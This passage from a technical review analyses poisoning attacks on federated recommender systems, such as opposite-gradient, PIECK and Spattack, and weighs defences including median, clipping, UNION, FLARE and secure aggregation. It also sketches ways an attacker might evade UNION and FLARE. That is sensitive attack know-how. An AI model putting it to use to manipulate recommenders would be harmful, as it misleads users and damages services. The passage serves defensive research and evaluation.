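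This also makes a late attack more damaging. Opposite gradients quickly reduced a partly trained model's accuracy under the median, whereas under the mean they only stopped it from learning more. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that the attacks were also more effective against the median than against the mean for the graph-based recommender FedGNN.

The trimmed mean did better when 1% of clients were malicious than a simple calculation would suggest. An average film in MovieLens-100K receives about 120 honest updates, counting negative samples. Trimming 1% from each end would remove only about one of the nine malicious updates, so the score should have been close to the plain mean's 0.055, but it was 0.227. The researchers probably trimmed a fixed number of updates from each end, equal to the number of malicious clients, which few real servers would know. That would make the trimmed mean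 behave much like the median on unpopular items.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues left the trimmed mean and Krum out of tests in which each account could alter only a limited number of items, because both rules assume the same number of malicious updates for every item. In those tests, some items receive many malicious updates and others few, so any fixed number would be too high for some and too low for others.

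With the limit on items, the median tolerated a larger share of malicious clients on MovieLens. On MovieLens-1M, its HR@5 fell by 22% instead of 87% when 3% of clients were malicious, but it still fell by 86% when 5% were. On MovieLens-100K, it fell by 53% at 5%. On Steam, the limited attack by 1% of clients raised the median's HR@5 from about 0.28 to 0.33, an odd result that the paper does not explain. That was still far below the plain mean's 0.573 without an attack, and at 3% the median's HR@5 fell by 90%.

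### Why clipping protects films better than games

To cancel the honest updates to an item, malicious gradients must add up to the negative of the honest gradients' sum. If only a few accounts send them, each gradient has to be long, and clipping shortens it. In MovieLens-1M, an average film receives about 540 honest updates, so with 61 malicious accounts, each false gradient might need to be up to nine times as long as a typical honest one.

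An average Steam game receives about 45 honest updates, and an attacker with a 1% share controls 37 accounts. Each false gradient is then about as long as an honest one, or shorter if the honest ones partly cancel out, so a reasonable clipping limit does not shorten it. This would explain why norm clipping and the plain mean gave nearly the same HR@5 on Steam at every share under the opposite-gradient attack.

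Gradient length only partly explains how well clipping works. With 3% of clients malicious, a false gradient for an average film could be up to four times as long as an honest one in MovieLens-100K and about three times as long in MovieLens-1M. If only length mattered, clipping should help at least as much on MovieLens-100K, but the recommender still lost 41% of its accuracy there, compared with 5% on MovieLens-1M.

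Clipping was the most effective rule on MovieLens against attackers who sent identical random noise for every item. With 10% of clients malicious, the recommender lost 36% of its HR@5 on each MovieLens dataset under clipping and more than 90% under the median. Spattack's noise is much larger than honest gradients, so clipping removes most of it. On Steam, the recommender still lost 97% of its HR@5 under clipping with 5% of clients malicious, because 197 clipped malicious updates are enough to outweigh about 45 honest ones.

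*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes an attack on ordinary federated learning that gets around clipping by scaling every malicious update to exactly the permitted length. To stop it, the server would need a limit so low that it would greatly reduce accuracy.

### Random noise puts the threshold to the test

Noise is a good test of the threshold formula because it changes direction from round to round. The median stays within the range of the honest updates as long as they are the majority, and the noise has little lasting effect. Once most updates are malicious, the median can return the noise itself.

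The next table shows how much HR@5 falls under median aggregation when the attacker sends noise for every item. The predicted threshold is the share of malicious clients at which half the updates for an unused item should be malicious.

| Dataset | Predicted threshold | Loss at 5% malicious | Loss at 10% | Loss at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 6.3% | 15% | 96% | 91% |
| MovieLens-1M | 4.5% | 96% | 92% | 88% |
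| Steam | 0.6% | 90% | 84% | 82% |

Every result matches the formula's prediction. The median withstood the attack only on MovieLens-100K at 5%, the only case below the threshold. The pattern was the same when attackers could alter only a limited number of items. At 5%, the losses were 12%, 74% and 86% on the three datasets.

These results also support including negative samples when counting the clients that update each item, as Zhang, Li and colleagues do. If honest updates for an item came only from users who had viewed it, malicious updates in a 5% attack on MovieLens-100K would have outnumbered honest ones for much of the catalogue, and the damage should have been severe.

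On MovieLens-1M, HR@5 with median aggregation fell from 0.31 to 0.012 when 5% of clients were malicious. This drop is surprising because the 317 malicious accounts outnumber the honest clients only on films with fewer than about 35 viewers, and those films account for few of the users' choices.

The damaged films probably took the top places in the recommendation lists, as obscure games seem to have done on Steam under the plain mean. The trimmed mean results support this. HR@5 was 0.023, well below chance, but HR@10 was 0.161, well above the 0.099 expected from guessing. The model apparently still ranked many of the hidden films well, just behind a few damaged ones. An attacker may therefore be able to ruin the top of everyone's list by controlling only the films that hardly anyone watches.

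### Reversing the median without a majority

The threshold does not explain the damage from opposite gradients. With 3% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M, even an unwatched film receives about 282 honest updates and 186 malicious ones. Honest clients should therefore have a majority on every film, but the recommender still lost 87% of its accuracy under median aggregation.

The likely reason is that honest clients disagree. Suppose d honest clients update a film, and a share s of them, more than half, send a negative value for one number in its embedding. The others send a positive value. Without an attack the median is negative. If f malicious clients all send positive values, the median becomes positive when

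(1 − s)d + f > sd

which rearranges to

f > (2s − 1)d

If all the honest clients agree on the sign of an update, the attacker needs a majority to reverse the median. If only 55% agree, 101 malicious clients can reverse the median of 1,000 honest updates. The 186 malicious clients in MovieLens-1M could reverse it whenever fewer than about 59% agreed.

Honest gradients for an item agree least when training starts. User embeddings begin as random numbers centred on zero, so these gradients are about equally likely to be positive or negative. They should become more alike as the model learns which films are popular. A small attack may fail to stop this, while a slightly larger one prevents it from starting, which would explain why accuracy collapses so suddenly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do not measure how much the gradients agree, so this explanation remains untested.

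Random noise is less effective at exploiting disagreement because it pushes in a new direction each round. That would explain why, at the same 5% share on MovieLens-100K, median aggregation lost 15% under noise and 85% under opposite gradients.

*Hammer and Anvil* describes a related weakness in ordinary federated learning, in a rule that averages clients' updates in groups and then takes the median of the group averages. An attacker could shift any one parameter only slightly, but the shifts added up across the model to a large change in the attacker's chosen direction. The attack did not need to take over the median for any single parameter.

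### Promoting a film

Researchers have claimed since at least 2021 that standard defences cannot stop promotion attacks. That year, Zhang, Huang and colleagues called these defences "not effective enough" against PipAttack. Zhang, Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for PIECK, but their results are more mixed. The table gives ER@10 for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100K with 5% of clients malicious, and the last column gives accuracy under PIECK-UEA.

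| Rule | A-hum | PIECK-IPE | PIECK-UEA | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.1% | 87.5% | 93.4% | 57.7% |
| Norm clipping | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 55.3% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |
| Krum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 51.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.5% | 81.8% | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 29.8% | 79.0% | 59.2% | 55.7% |
| Bulyan | 33.7% | 49.4% | 79.0% | 55.3% |

Norm clipping, the median and Krum stopped all three attacks almost completely. The other rules did not stop any of them.

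The rules performed differently because of the number of updates each item receives. An unwatched film receives on average about 63 honest updates and 49 malicious ones, so 44% of its updates are malicious. That is just below the share that the median and Krum can tolerate. The trimmed mean in this test removed only 5% of the values from each end, and Multi-Krum removed about 10% of the updates. Bulyan combined these two steps, and even in theory it tolerates only about 25%. All three rules therefore kept most of the malicious updates. Clipping has no such limit, and it probably worked because PIECK and A-hum needed large gradients to overcome the honest clients.

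The median's success depends on the dataset. Zhang, Li and colleagues say other datasets showed similar trends but do not report those results. By their formula, a 5% attack would supply about 98% of the updates for an item in Amazon Digital Music that nobody had bought. If the median stopped the attack there too, something other than the honest majority must have protected the item. The researchers also tuned each rule for the best result, which a server could not easily do against an unknown attack.

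The results for the neural recommender are harder to explain. On the same dataset and with the same share of malicious clients, all three attacks reached 100% of users under all six rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the recommender's scoring network makes it easy to poison. That could account for A-hum, which sends gradients for the network and could accumulate many small changes to it. But every client updates the network, so the malicious 5% are a small minority of those updating it. PIECK also sends gradients only for the target item's embedding, not for the network.

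Disagreement between honest clients may be part of the answer. By the formula above, 49 malicious clients can reverse the sign of the median of 63 honest values unless nearly 90% of those values share a sign. Users' gradients might agree this closely in matrix factorisation but not after passing through a scoring network. Measuring honest gradients in both models would test this.

### When the attacker has only a few accounts

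Yan and colleagues tested the same rules against subgroup Spattack, with a neural recommender and at most about eight malicious accounts. The table gives ER@5 inside and outside the target group.

| Rule | MovieLens-100K: inside | Outside | MovieLens-1M: inside | Outside | Steam: inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Norm clipping | 100% | 16.6% | 60.4% | 1.4% | 32.8% | 0.7% |
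| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 41.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 85.7% | 5.1% | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Krum | 76.5% | 0.9% | 100% | 9.6% | 100% | 49.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 6.8% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 10.0% | 3.9% |
| Bulyan | 100% | 6.8% | 76.9% | 3.2% | 91.2% | 6.2% |

Some of these figures cannot be exact. The target group in MovieLens-100K had seven users, and no number of users out of seven gives 76.5%. The Steam group had 61 users, and no number out of 61 gives 10.0% or 91.2%. The 10.0% may be a misprint for 100.0%, which would mean that Multi-Krum failed where it appears to have succeeded.

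The median blocked the attack on both MovieLens datasets. This shows only that the median can stop a very small attack on a neural recommender, since Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the median failed on MovieLens-100K when 5% of clients were malicious.

On Steam, the median failed even though honest clients should have had a majority. Across the full set of clients, a game that nobody has played would receive about 22 honest updates on average, compared with seven or eight malicious ones. Selecting clients in small groups could explain the failure. Yan and colleagues report a batch size of 256. If that is the number of clients in each round, and each client draws one negative per positive, the game would receive only about 1.5 honest updates per round. In more than half of the rounds that included a malicious account, the game would receive at most one honest update. The median of two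 updates is their average, so the larger gradient dominates. The same calculation gives about 17 honest updates per round for an unwatched film in MovieLens-100K and 12 in MovieLens-1M, enough to outnumber the updates from one or two attackers.

### When a defence helps the attacker

In the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the trimmed mean raised A-hum's ER@10 from 31.1% to 34.5%, and Bulyan raised it to 33.7%. Both increases are small enough that chance could explain part of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a rule may discard the few honest updates that oppose the target, as well as updates that would have raised the scores of competing items.

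Yan and colleagues also give their MovieLens-100K results with Bulyan as an example. The attack already reached everyone in the target group, so the only change was outside it, where ER@5 rose from 6.3% to 6.8%.

Their results contain much larger increases. On MovieLens-100K, norm clipping raised ER@10 outside the group from 38% to 81%. On Steam, the median and Krum both raised it from 58% to 100%, so the item reached every eligible user. This was more exposure than the attacker wanted and would make the attack easier to notice, but it would benefit someone who wanted to promote a game to everyone.

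Much of the increase on Steam could be due to weaker competition from other games. HR@10 was 6.2% under the median instead of 7.9%, so the model was worse at finding games that users would choose. If those games receive lower scores, a promoted game needs a smaller boost to outrank them.

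## What do defences built for recommenders add?

When malicious clients send most of the updates for an item, the server cannot identify the honest ones from those updates alone. Some defences designed for recommenders therefore limit how far an item's embedding can move in a round, so an attacker gains less by outnumbering the honest clients. Others evaluate each client's whole upload, since honest clients are a large majority overall. A third group changes the training on honest devices so that an attacker gains less by copying popular items.

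One of these defences protected a neural recommender from promotion attacks that got past all the standard aggregation rules. But most of the defences have been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and newer attacks by other researchers have at least partly evaded two of them.

### Limiting how far an item can move

Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems*, introduced a server-side defence called HiCS alongside their PSMU attack. The server keeps a "gradient bank" of updates it has received but not yet applied. As Yin, Xu and colleagues describe it, the server adds each round's updates to the bank and takes out only the z largest values. It clips these to a limit based on their average size, averages them and applies the result. Smaller values stay in the bank and build up until they are among the z largest.

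Holding updates back gives honest clients time to counteract false ones. *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (2024) makes this argument for UCSU, a related defence for recommenders with no central server, where users exchange gradients with their neighbours and each user clips the gradients they receive. False gradients for a target item have to build up before they take effect, while honest gradients get more and more chances to dilute them. The argument relies on honest users outnumbering attackers.

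That is true of the whole user base but often false for a single item. Suppose a value has to reach about 5 to be among the z largest. On a Steam game that nobody has played, 197 malicious clients sending 0.1 each add up to 19.7 in one round, and the 22 honest clients expected to update the game could cancel only 2.2 of that with updates of the same size. The false update leaves the bank at once. If real players' updates to a little-known game add up to 0.2 per round, they would stay in the bank for 25 rounds. On unpopular items, the bank may therefore delay honest learning more than it delays an attack. Large false values also raise the clipping limit, because the limit depends on the average size of the values taken out of the bank.

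Yin, Xu and colleagues tested their PoisonFRS attack on four datasets, with fake accounts making up 0.03% to 0.5% of users. They report that it was still "strongly effective" against the HiCS defence, even though the attacker did not know which rule the server used and so had not adapted the attack to evade HiCS.

Another of their results suggests that capping the length of item embeddings might weaken PoisonFRS, at least in matrix factorisation, where an item's score is proportional to that length. The attack aims to make the target's embedding λ times as long as the average of a few popular ones. On the Yelp dataset, few users saw the target when λ was 1, and the attack reached full strength when λ was about 10. Much of its power therefore comes from making the embedding far longer than a popular item's. Clipping each update does not prevent this, because an embedding can grow over many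 rounds.

### Judging clients by everything they upload

Yu and colleagues designed UNION to counter their own ClusterAttack, which pulls item embeddings into a few tight groups. UNION runs partly on users' devices and partly on the server.

Each honest client adds a contrastive loss to its normal training. For every item in the user's history, this loss pulls the item's embedding towards that of another item in that history and pushes it away from those of 15 random items the user has not chosen. Over time, this spreads the item embeddings more evenly.

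The server then checks each client's upload in four steps:

1. It applies that client's gradient alone to a copy of the item embeddings.
2. It picks 500 random items and calculates the average squared distance between pairs of them.
3. It tests whether the clients' averages form one group or two, by comparing how much tighter they become when split with how much tighter random numbers would become.
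4. If there are two groups, it discards every upload in the smaller one.

The surviving uploads go to an ordinary rule such as Multi-Krum or norm clipping. The table shows how much HR@5 fell for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M when 5% of clients were malicious, compared with an undefended model under no attack.

| Attack | No defence | Multi-Krum with UNION | Norm clipping with UNION |
|---|---|---|---|
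| FedAttack | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| LIE | 11% | 3% | 2% |
| Fang | 21% | 3% | 2% |
| ClusterAttack | 45% | 7% | 6% |

The accuracy cost appears to be small, since even under attack the defended models came within a few per cent of the unattacked score.

UNION avoids the problem of sparse aggregation because the server counts clients rather than updates to an item. In a round with 50 clients, of whom 5% are malicious on average, the attacker almost never controls a majority. Discarding a malicious client's upload removes its updates to every unpopular item, so a filter that caught all the malicious clients would restore an honest majority for every item. The filter could also discard honest clients if their updates happened to form a small, separate group.

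However, the filter can only catch clients whose uploads noticeably change the spread of the embeddings. An attacker promoting one film out of 3,706 changes a single embedding. That film has a 13% chance of being among the 500 the server picks, and if picked, it appears in only 0.4% of the pairs. Unless the update moves that embedding very far, the average will barely change. Yu and colleagues tested UNION only against untargeted attacks.

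The filter also depends on honest clients training with the contrastive loss. Yu and colleagues found that the averages for honest and malicious uploads formed two distinct groups with the loss but overlapped without it, which left the server little basis for separating them. A company that writes its own app can build the loss in, but users who had not updated it would send uploads that looked more like an attacker's.

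The contrastive loss may have another benefit, which Yu and colleagues do not discuss. The 15 random items are extra negative samples, so many more honest clients send updates for items that nobody has used. By a rough calculation, if 5% of clients are malicious, their share of updates for such an item would fall from 53% to about 9% on MovieLens-1M, from 90% to about 36% on Steam, and from 98% to only about 79% on Amazon Digital Music. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because they assume that every user has a history of average length. The drawback would be larger uploads, since an average MovieLens-1M client would send updates for about half of the catalogue instead of about 9%.

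A server could also score each client by how much it contributes to training, but any such score needs a standard to measure contributions against. If that standard is agreement with other clients, people with unusual tastes will score badly, even though their updates are the ones that train the model on obscure items.

### Checking which parameters a client touches

A server could also look at which items a client updates and ignore the values it sends. In *Sparsification Under Siege*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a defence of this kind, FLARE, for compressed federated learning, where clients save bandwidth by sending only their largest parameters and a list of which ones they sent.

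The server first compares each pair of clients' lists, dividing the number of parameters on both lists by the number on at least one. It averages each client's results to give that client a score, and excludes any client that scores below 0.6 times the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. It then compares whether the remaining clients raised or lowered the parameters they have in common. Malicious clients working together tend to make the same changes, so the server excludes tight clusters of similar clients.

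Jin and colleagues tested FLARE on image classification with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. It kept accuracy high and stable under four attacks, including some that made other defences collapse. Detection became less reliable when clients sent a smaller share of their parameters.

That last result is a bad sign for recommenders, where updates are sparse for a different reason. An image-classification client computes an update for every parameter but sends only about half of them. Two random lists of that length would score one third. An average Steam client has updates for only about 61 of 5,134 games, counting negative samples, and two random lists of that length would score about 0.6%. Popular games would raise the score, but people who play only obscure games would still score low, so the server might exclude them because of their taste.

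The second check has a problem with small attacks because, by default, a cluster must include about a fifth of the clients. Jin and colleagues tested attackers who controlled 20% to 40% of clients, enough to form a cluster. An attacker with 5% could not form one without honest clients in it.

Yin, Xu and colleagues show how an attacker could pass simpler checks. Besides the target, each PoisonFRS account updates 59 other items, many of them popular. On Yelp, the account they followed updated 83 different items during the whole attack. Real users averaged 76 and ranged from 28 to 2,046, so counting items would not have exposed the account. A server might also notice several accounts sending identical updates, so the researchers added random noise to each update. The attack worked just as well, reaching 72% to 79% of users.

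### Changing the training on honest devices

The PIECK attacks devised by Zhang, Li and colleagues find popular items by looking for embeddings that change a lot between rounds, then use those items as models for the target. The researchers considered limiting these changes as a defence, but they expected the right limit to be hard to find. A limit also would not help if public sales or play counts already showed which items were popular.

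Their defence instead makes this knowledge less useful. Each honest client finds the popular items by the same method as the attacker, then trains on

L − β·R₁ − γ·R₂

where L is its normal loss and β and γ are weights. R₁ is the average cosine similarity between popular items and the other items in the client's training data, with more weight on the most popular ones. R₂ measures how much the popular items' embeddings differ from the user's own embedding, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Training makes the loss as small as possible, so the minus signs mean that it increases both quantities.

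Ordinary and popular items therefore become more alike, so an attacker has fewer distinctive features to copy. Popular items also become less similar to users, which makes them poor substitutes for users.

With 5% of clients malicious on MovieLens-100K, the defence reduced ER@10 for matrix factorisation from 87% to 1.3% under PIECK-IPE, and from 93% to zero under PIECK-UEA. Norm clipping and the median did about as well in that test. The larger gain was on the neural recommender, where A-hum and both PIECK attacks reached every user under all six standard rules but no users under the new defence.

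The defence reduced accuracy moderately. With it, HR@10 for matrix factorisation was 56.3% under PIECK-IPE and 55.9% under PIECK-UEA, compared with 57.7% under the same attacks with no defence. For the neural recommender, HR@10 fell from about 45% to just under 44% in the A-hum and PIECK-UEA tests. The drop was larger when clients trained matrix factorisation with the pairwise loss, from about 57% to 54%. Training rounds on MovieLens-1M took 0.47 seconds longer for matrix factorisation and 1.13 seconds longer for the neural recommender.

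The defence also protected less well further down the list. Under the PIECK-IPE attack, the target item reached the top five recommendations for 0.5% of users but the top 20 for 7%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested each term separately, and the results do not fit their explanation very well. They designed R₂ to stop PIECK-UEA, but R₂ alone left that attack with an ER@10 of 69%. They designed R₁ to stop PIECK-IPE, but R₁ alone reduced that attack only to 26%, while it reduced PIECK-UEA to zero. The two terms clearly work better together, but it is less clear why, which makes it harder to predict how well they would work against a new attack.

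Yan and colleagues ran such a test with subgroup Spattack, which promotes an item to one group of users. The attack used far fewer malicious accounts than the original tests did. The table gives ER@5.

| Dataset | Inside the group: no defence | With PIECK's defence | Outside the group: no defence | With PIECK's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 100% | 42.9% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| MovieLens-1M | 100% | 61.5% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
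| Steam | 100% | 50.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

The defence roughly halved the attack's reach inside the group. On MovieLens-100K, where the group had only seven users, the item still appeared in the top five for three of them and in the top ten for five. On Steam, it appeared in the top ten for everyone in the group.

The median did better on both MovieLens datasets, and norm clipping did better on Steam. But norm clipping cut HR@10 on Steam from 7.9% to 6.5%, while PIECK's defence cut it to 7.6%.

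The defence may have been less effective here because subgroup Spattack relies on items linked to the group instead of popular ones, and PIECK's two terms do little to disguise the group's items.

Like UNION, this defence needs honest clients to run extra code, but the server does not have to inspect individual uploads. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe every honest client as using both terms. If only some did, R₁ would have less influence on the shared item embeddings, and R₂ would not help users whose devices did not run it.

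### Should popular and obscure items be alike or far apart?

Other researchers have tried to protect recommenders by doing the opposite of PIECK's first term. In *Robust federated contrastive recommender system against targeted model poisoning attack*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) first developed CL4FedRec to improve accuracy. It gives each client more to learn from by adding a contrastive loss that uses altered copies of embeddings. Unexpectedly, it also made promotion attacks more effective. Contrastive training spreads item embeddings more evenly, so an attacker can more easily move a target close to popular items.

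They then added a term that keeps items with different levels of popularity apart. They report that this version, rCL4FedRec, improved both accuracy and robustness on four datasets.

The finding is a problem for UNION, which deliberately spreads embeddings evenly. This makes ClusterAttack less effective but may help an attacker promote an item. The two studies use different contrastive losses, so the effect may not carry over to UNION. Running PipAttack or PIECK on a recommender protected by UNION would test this.

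rCL4FedRec conflicts with PIECK's defence. In matrix factorisation, a target item gains from resembling popular items only if popular items score higher than others. PIECK's defence reduces this gain by making popular and other items more alike. rCL4FedRec keeps them apart, so the target's embedding has to move further to resemble those of popular items. Either defence could work, but a server that used both would push the same embeddings in opposite directions.

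Nguyen (2026), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Sequential Recommendation with Sparse and Poisoned Data*, also keeps items apart. The system, FORTRESS, is for recommenders that follow the order of users' choices. Clients use contrastive losses to cope with short histories, plus a term that discourages sudden changes in a user's apparent interests. Nguyen expects the contrastive training to make attacks easier, as Yuan, Yang and colleagues found, so the server takes an extra step after combining the updates. For each popular item i, it reduces

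−ln [e^(1/τ) / Σ_j e^(sim(v_i, v_j)/τ)]

where the sum covers a set of suspicious items, sim is the similarity of two embeddings and τ is a constant. Reducing this loss pushes suspicious items away from popular ones. A second term keeps the embeddings around each popular item close together, so that a bad item has more trouble blending in.

The defence depends on which items count as suspicious. Nguyen describes them as "suspicious or low-visibility items" but gives no rule for choosing them. The server cannot see users' histories. It could count the clients that update each item, but negative samples and fake accounts would distort the count. If it treated every obscure item as suspicious, it would penalise legitimate new items along with those that attackers are promoting.

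The formula would also penalise the most promising new items most, because the server pushes an item harder the more similar it is to the popular one. Suppose τ is 0.2, and two new songs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a current hit. The server pushes the first song about 20 times as hard as the second. If fans of the hit like the first song, the defence works against a good recommendation.

Nguyen's summary describes FORTRESS as giving unreliable clients less weight, but in the algorithm the server weights each client by the number of interactions it holds. If clients report that number themselves, an attacker can exaggerate it, as the UA-FedRec attack did.

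Nguyen reports that FORTRESS was more accurate and more robust than earlier methods when tested against versions of the A-hum and PSMU attacks. The tests used two Amazon datasets and the MIND news dataset. Nguyen gives no figures in this report.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker can study any defence that runs on users' devices, because the same software runs on the attacker's own accounts. Yu and colleagues therefore tested UNION against a version of ClusterAttack that included the contrastive loss to make its uploads look more normal. With 1% of clients malicious and UNION combined with Multi-Krum, the ordinary ClusterAttack reduced HR@5 by 4.8% and the adapted version by only 0.7%. With UNION and norm clipping, the ordinary attack reduced it by 2.8% and the adapted version did not reduce it. The contrastive loss weakened the attack because it spreads out the embeddings that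 ClusterAttack tries to gather together.

This test was useful, but it covered only one way of adapting. The server reduces each upload to a single number, the average distance between items, and an attacker can do damage without changing it. For example, malicious clients could try to rotate all the item embeddings around the origin by a small angle each round. The distances between items would stay almost the same, but the scores would change because users' own embeddings would not rotate too. With 50 of 6,040 clients selected per round, each device could update its user's embedding only about once every 120 rounds. A test could show whether norm clipping would keep the rotation too slow to matter.

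Zhang, Li and colleagues tested their defence against attacks that did not take it into account. An attacker who knew about the defence could run the defended software on accounts with realistic histories to get user embeddings that R₂ had already moved away from popular items. The attacker could then promote the target item directly to those simulated users. The defence stopped A-hum, which also simulates users, but A-hum starts from random embeddings rather than ones produced by defended training.

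Nguyen tested FORTRESS against attacks from 2022 and 2023, and Jin and colleagues tested FLARE against four general-purpose attacks. Neither paper describes an attack designed to evade its own defence. An attacker might be able to evade FLARE just by adding popular items to each account's list and splitting the accounts into groups that send different updates.

### What a guarantee would require

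Proofs for defences of this kind predate most of the attacks. *Robust Federated Recommendation System* (2020) considers recommenders trained with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. It shows that malicious clients can disguise false model parameters well enough to get past existing defences, and proposes filtering clients by their gradients instead. It proves that this filter is Byzantine-resilient, which means roughly that training makes progress despite malicious clients. The paper leaves targeted attacks to future work.

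A proof about overall training gives little assurance about one obscure game, since the model can train well overall while attackers push that game up every user's recommendation list. To protect the game, a guarantee would have to hold even when most of its updates are malicious. No aggregation rule can offer this using the game's updates alone, because the server would receive the same numbers if the honest and malicious clients swapped roles.

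Yan and colleagues suggest averaging the median update with a few of the updates nearest to it, which should reduce accuracy less than using the median alone. Bulyan's second step already does something similar. Both methods are limited because, if most of the updates for an item are malicious, the median and its nearest neighbours probably will be too.

A limit on movement does give a guarantee, although a modest one. Suppose the server never lets an item's embedding move more than a distance c in one round. After R rounds, it has moved at most Rc, however many malicious clients there are. A user whose embedding has length ‖u‖ will then see the item's score in matrix factorisation change by at most

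R · c · ‖u‖

if the user's embedding stays the same. With c = 0.01 and ‖u‖ = 1, an item that needs another 1.5 points to reach the user's top ten will take at least 150 rounds. That might give the company time to notice the attack.

The same limit applies to a game that suddenly becomes popular with real players. Its score also needs at least 150 rounds to rise by 1.5 points, and probably more, because real players' updates do not all point the same way. A surprise hit and a promoted item can look much the same to the server, since both are obscure items that suddenly receive many updates raising their scores. FORTRESS penalises such surges, and HiCS would delay the early stages of a slow rise.

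A filter such as UNION's treats new items more fairly because it screens clients, not items. PIECK's first term might even help new items by making them resemble popular ones. The published accuracy figures cannot confirm this, because most of the hidden items used to compute HR@K are popular, so a defence could keep every new item off users' lists with little effect on the score. A better test would add some new items that a group of honest users likes, promote others with fake accounts, and compare how many of each reach the users who would want them.

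## Can the server protect users' privacy and still check their updates?

To take the median of a film's updates, the server must know which clients sent one and what each sent. To use a filter such as UNION, it must read every client's whole upload. Both kinds of check weaken privacy, the main reason for training on users' devices, because the list of items a client updates is nearly a list of what its user has watched, read or bought.

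### What an upload reveals

The numbers in an upload can be as revealing as the list. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Federated Matrix Factorization*, proved that a server can work out a user's ratings from the gradients sent in two successive rounds. They studied recommenders that predict star ratings. Leaving out constants, a user with embedding u who gives film j a rating of r_j sends the gradient

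G_j = u(r_j − u·v_j)

The server knows G_j and v_j. Suppose film A has the embedding (2, 2) and film B has (2, 0), and a client sends (2, 1) for A and (−1, −0.5) for B. In both gradients the first number is twice the second, so the user's embedding must be (s, 0.5s) for some unknown s. Putting this into the formula gives

r_A = 2/s + 3s and r_B = 2s − 1/s

If ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, only s = 1 works, so the user gave A five stars and B one star. When ratings can take any value, the server needs the second round. By then the user's embedding has moved by an amount that depends on s in a known way, which provides the missing equation.

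The recommenders in most attack studies use yes-or-no interaction histories, and their negative samples help hide the items a user really interacted with. Mi and colleagues describe this protection as widely adopted. With one negative sample per positive, half of the items on a client's list are decoys.

Decoy films hide a client's history poorly if the server can read the gradients. In matrix factorisation, all of a client's gradients are multiples of its user embedding, and those for watched films point in the opposite direction to those for decoys, so the server can sort the films into two groups. It cannot identify the history from one round's gradients alone, but the history is usually the group with more popular films. If the client draws new decoys each round, the server can also identify the history as the group whose films recur.

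### How the usual protections affect robust aggregation

Whether fake items help or harm depends on what the client sends for them. Negative samples give unpopular items more honest updates, but dummy updates of zero can make the median zero, so the item's embedding stops changing, as happens with zero-padding. Fake items also make attackers harder to detect, because the server can no longer treat updates to items a user never opened as suspicious.

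A client can hide which items it rated by sending zeros for all the others, but only if the server cannot read the values. Chai and colleagues therefore used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up numbers without decrypting them. With 610 users and 2,560 films, one pass through all the users took 335 seconds when clients sent gradients only for the films they had rated, and 5,786 seconds when they also sent zeros for the rest. In this design, all users share one secret key, which they must keep from the server. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023) points out that this is hard to guarantee. The company running the server could register its own account and use the key to read everyone's gradients.

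**Secure aggregation** avoids the shared key. *Federated Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2021) describes a version in which each pair of clients agrees on random numbers. One client adds them to its update and the other subtracts them, so they cancel in the total. The server learns the sum for each item but not any one client's update. Zeros don't change the sum, but without individual updates the server can no longer compute a median or a trimmed mean, run Krum, or screen clients as UNION does.

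Even to compute a plain average, the server needs to know how many participants updated each item as well as the sum of their updates, according to the same paper. A second hidden sum could supply this count, with each client sending 1 for items it updated and 0 for the others. But a malicious client could send −20 for an item. If 22 honest clients had updated that item, the count would fall to 2 and the average would be 11 times too large.

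One compromise is to add up updates secretly within small groups of clients and take the median of the group totals. If 5% of clients were malicious, more than half of the groups would contain a malicious client once groups had 14 or more members. But in a recommender, most small groups would contain nobody with an update for a given unpopular item, so their totals and the median would be zero.

Summing updates also protects users less well on unpopular items. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) measures privacy by how many honest users' values go into each total. If 256 Steam clients took part in a round, an average game would receive about three honest updates, and many games would receive only one, so the total for each of those would be one person's gradient. The gradient would carry no name, but the server could link several games to the same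 person because that person's gradients would all be multiples of the same embedding. *PrivMVMF* (2022), which describes another encrypted recommender, concludes that combined gradients reveal only trivial information about users, but this is more convincing for popular items than for unpopular ones.

If each client adds **local noise** to its gradients before sending them, the server can still use any aggregation rule, but the rules work less well. Suppose 100 honest clients would all send −0.005 for one number in an item's embedding, and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Only about 54% of the values they send will be negative, so about eight malicious clients can make the median positive. Without noise, it would take more than 100. The noise also makes honest gradients about ten times as long, so the server has to raise its clipping limit about tenfold.

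### Hiding the items without sending the whole catalogue

Hiding a few real updates among thousands of zeros means sending a lot of data. *SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using two servers run by organisations that do not share what they receive. For each item it wants to update, a client creates a pair of keys and sends one to each server. Each server uses its key to compute a random-looking result for every item in the catalogue. The two servers' results add up to the client's gradient for the chosen item and to zero for every other item. Each server totals its results over all clients, and combining the two totals gives the sum of the gradients.

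The table shows how much data each client uploads per round for matrix factorisation with 64 numbers per item.

| Dataset | Items | Sending every item | SecEmb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1,682 | 0.86 MB | 0.17 MB |
| MovieLens-1M | 3,883 | 1.99 MB | 0.27 MB |
| MovieLens-25M | 62,423 | 31.96 MB | 0.51 MB |
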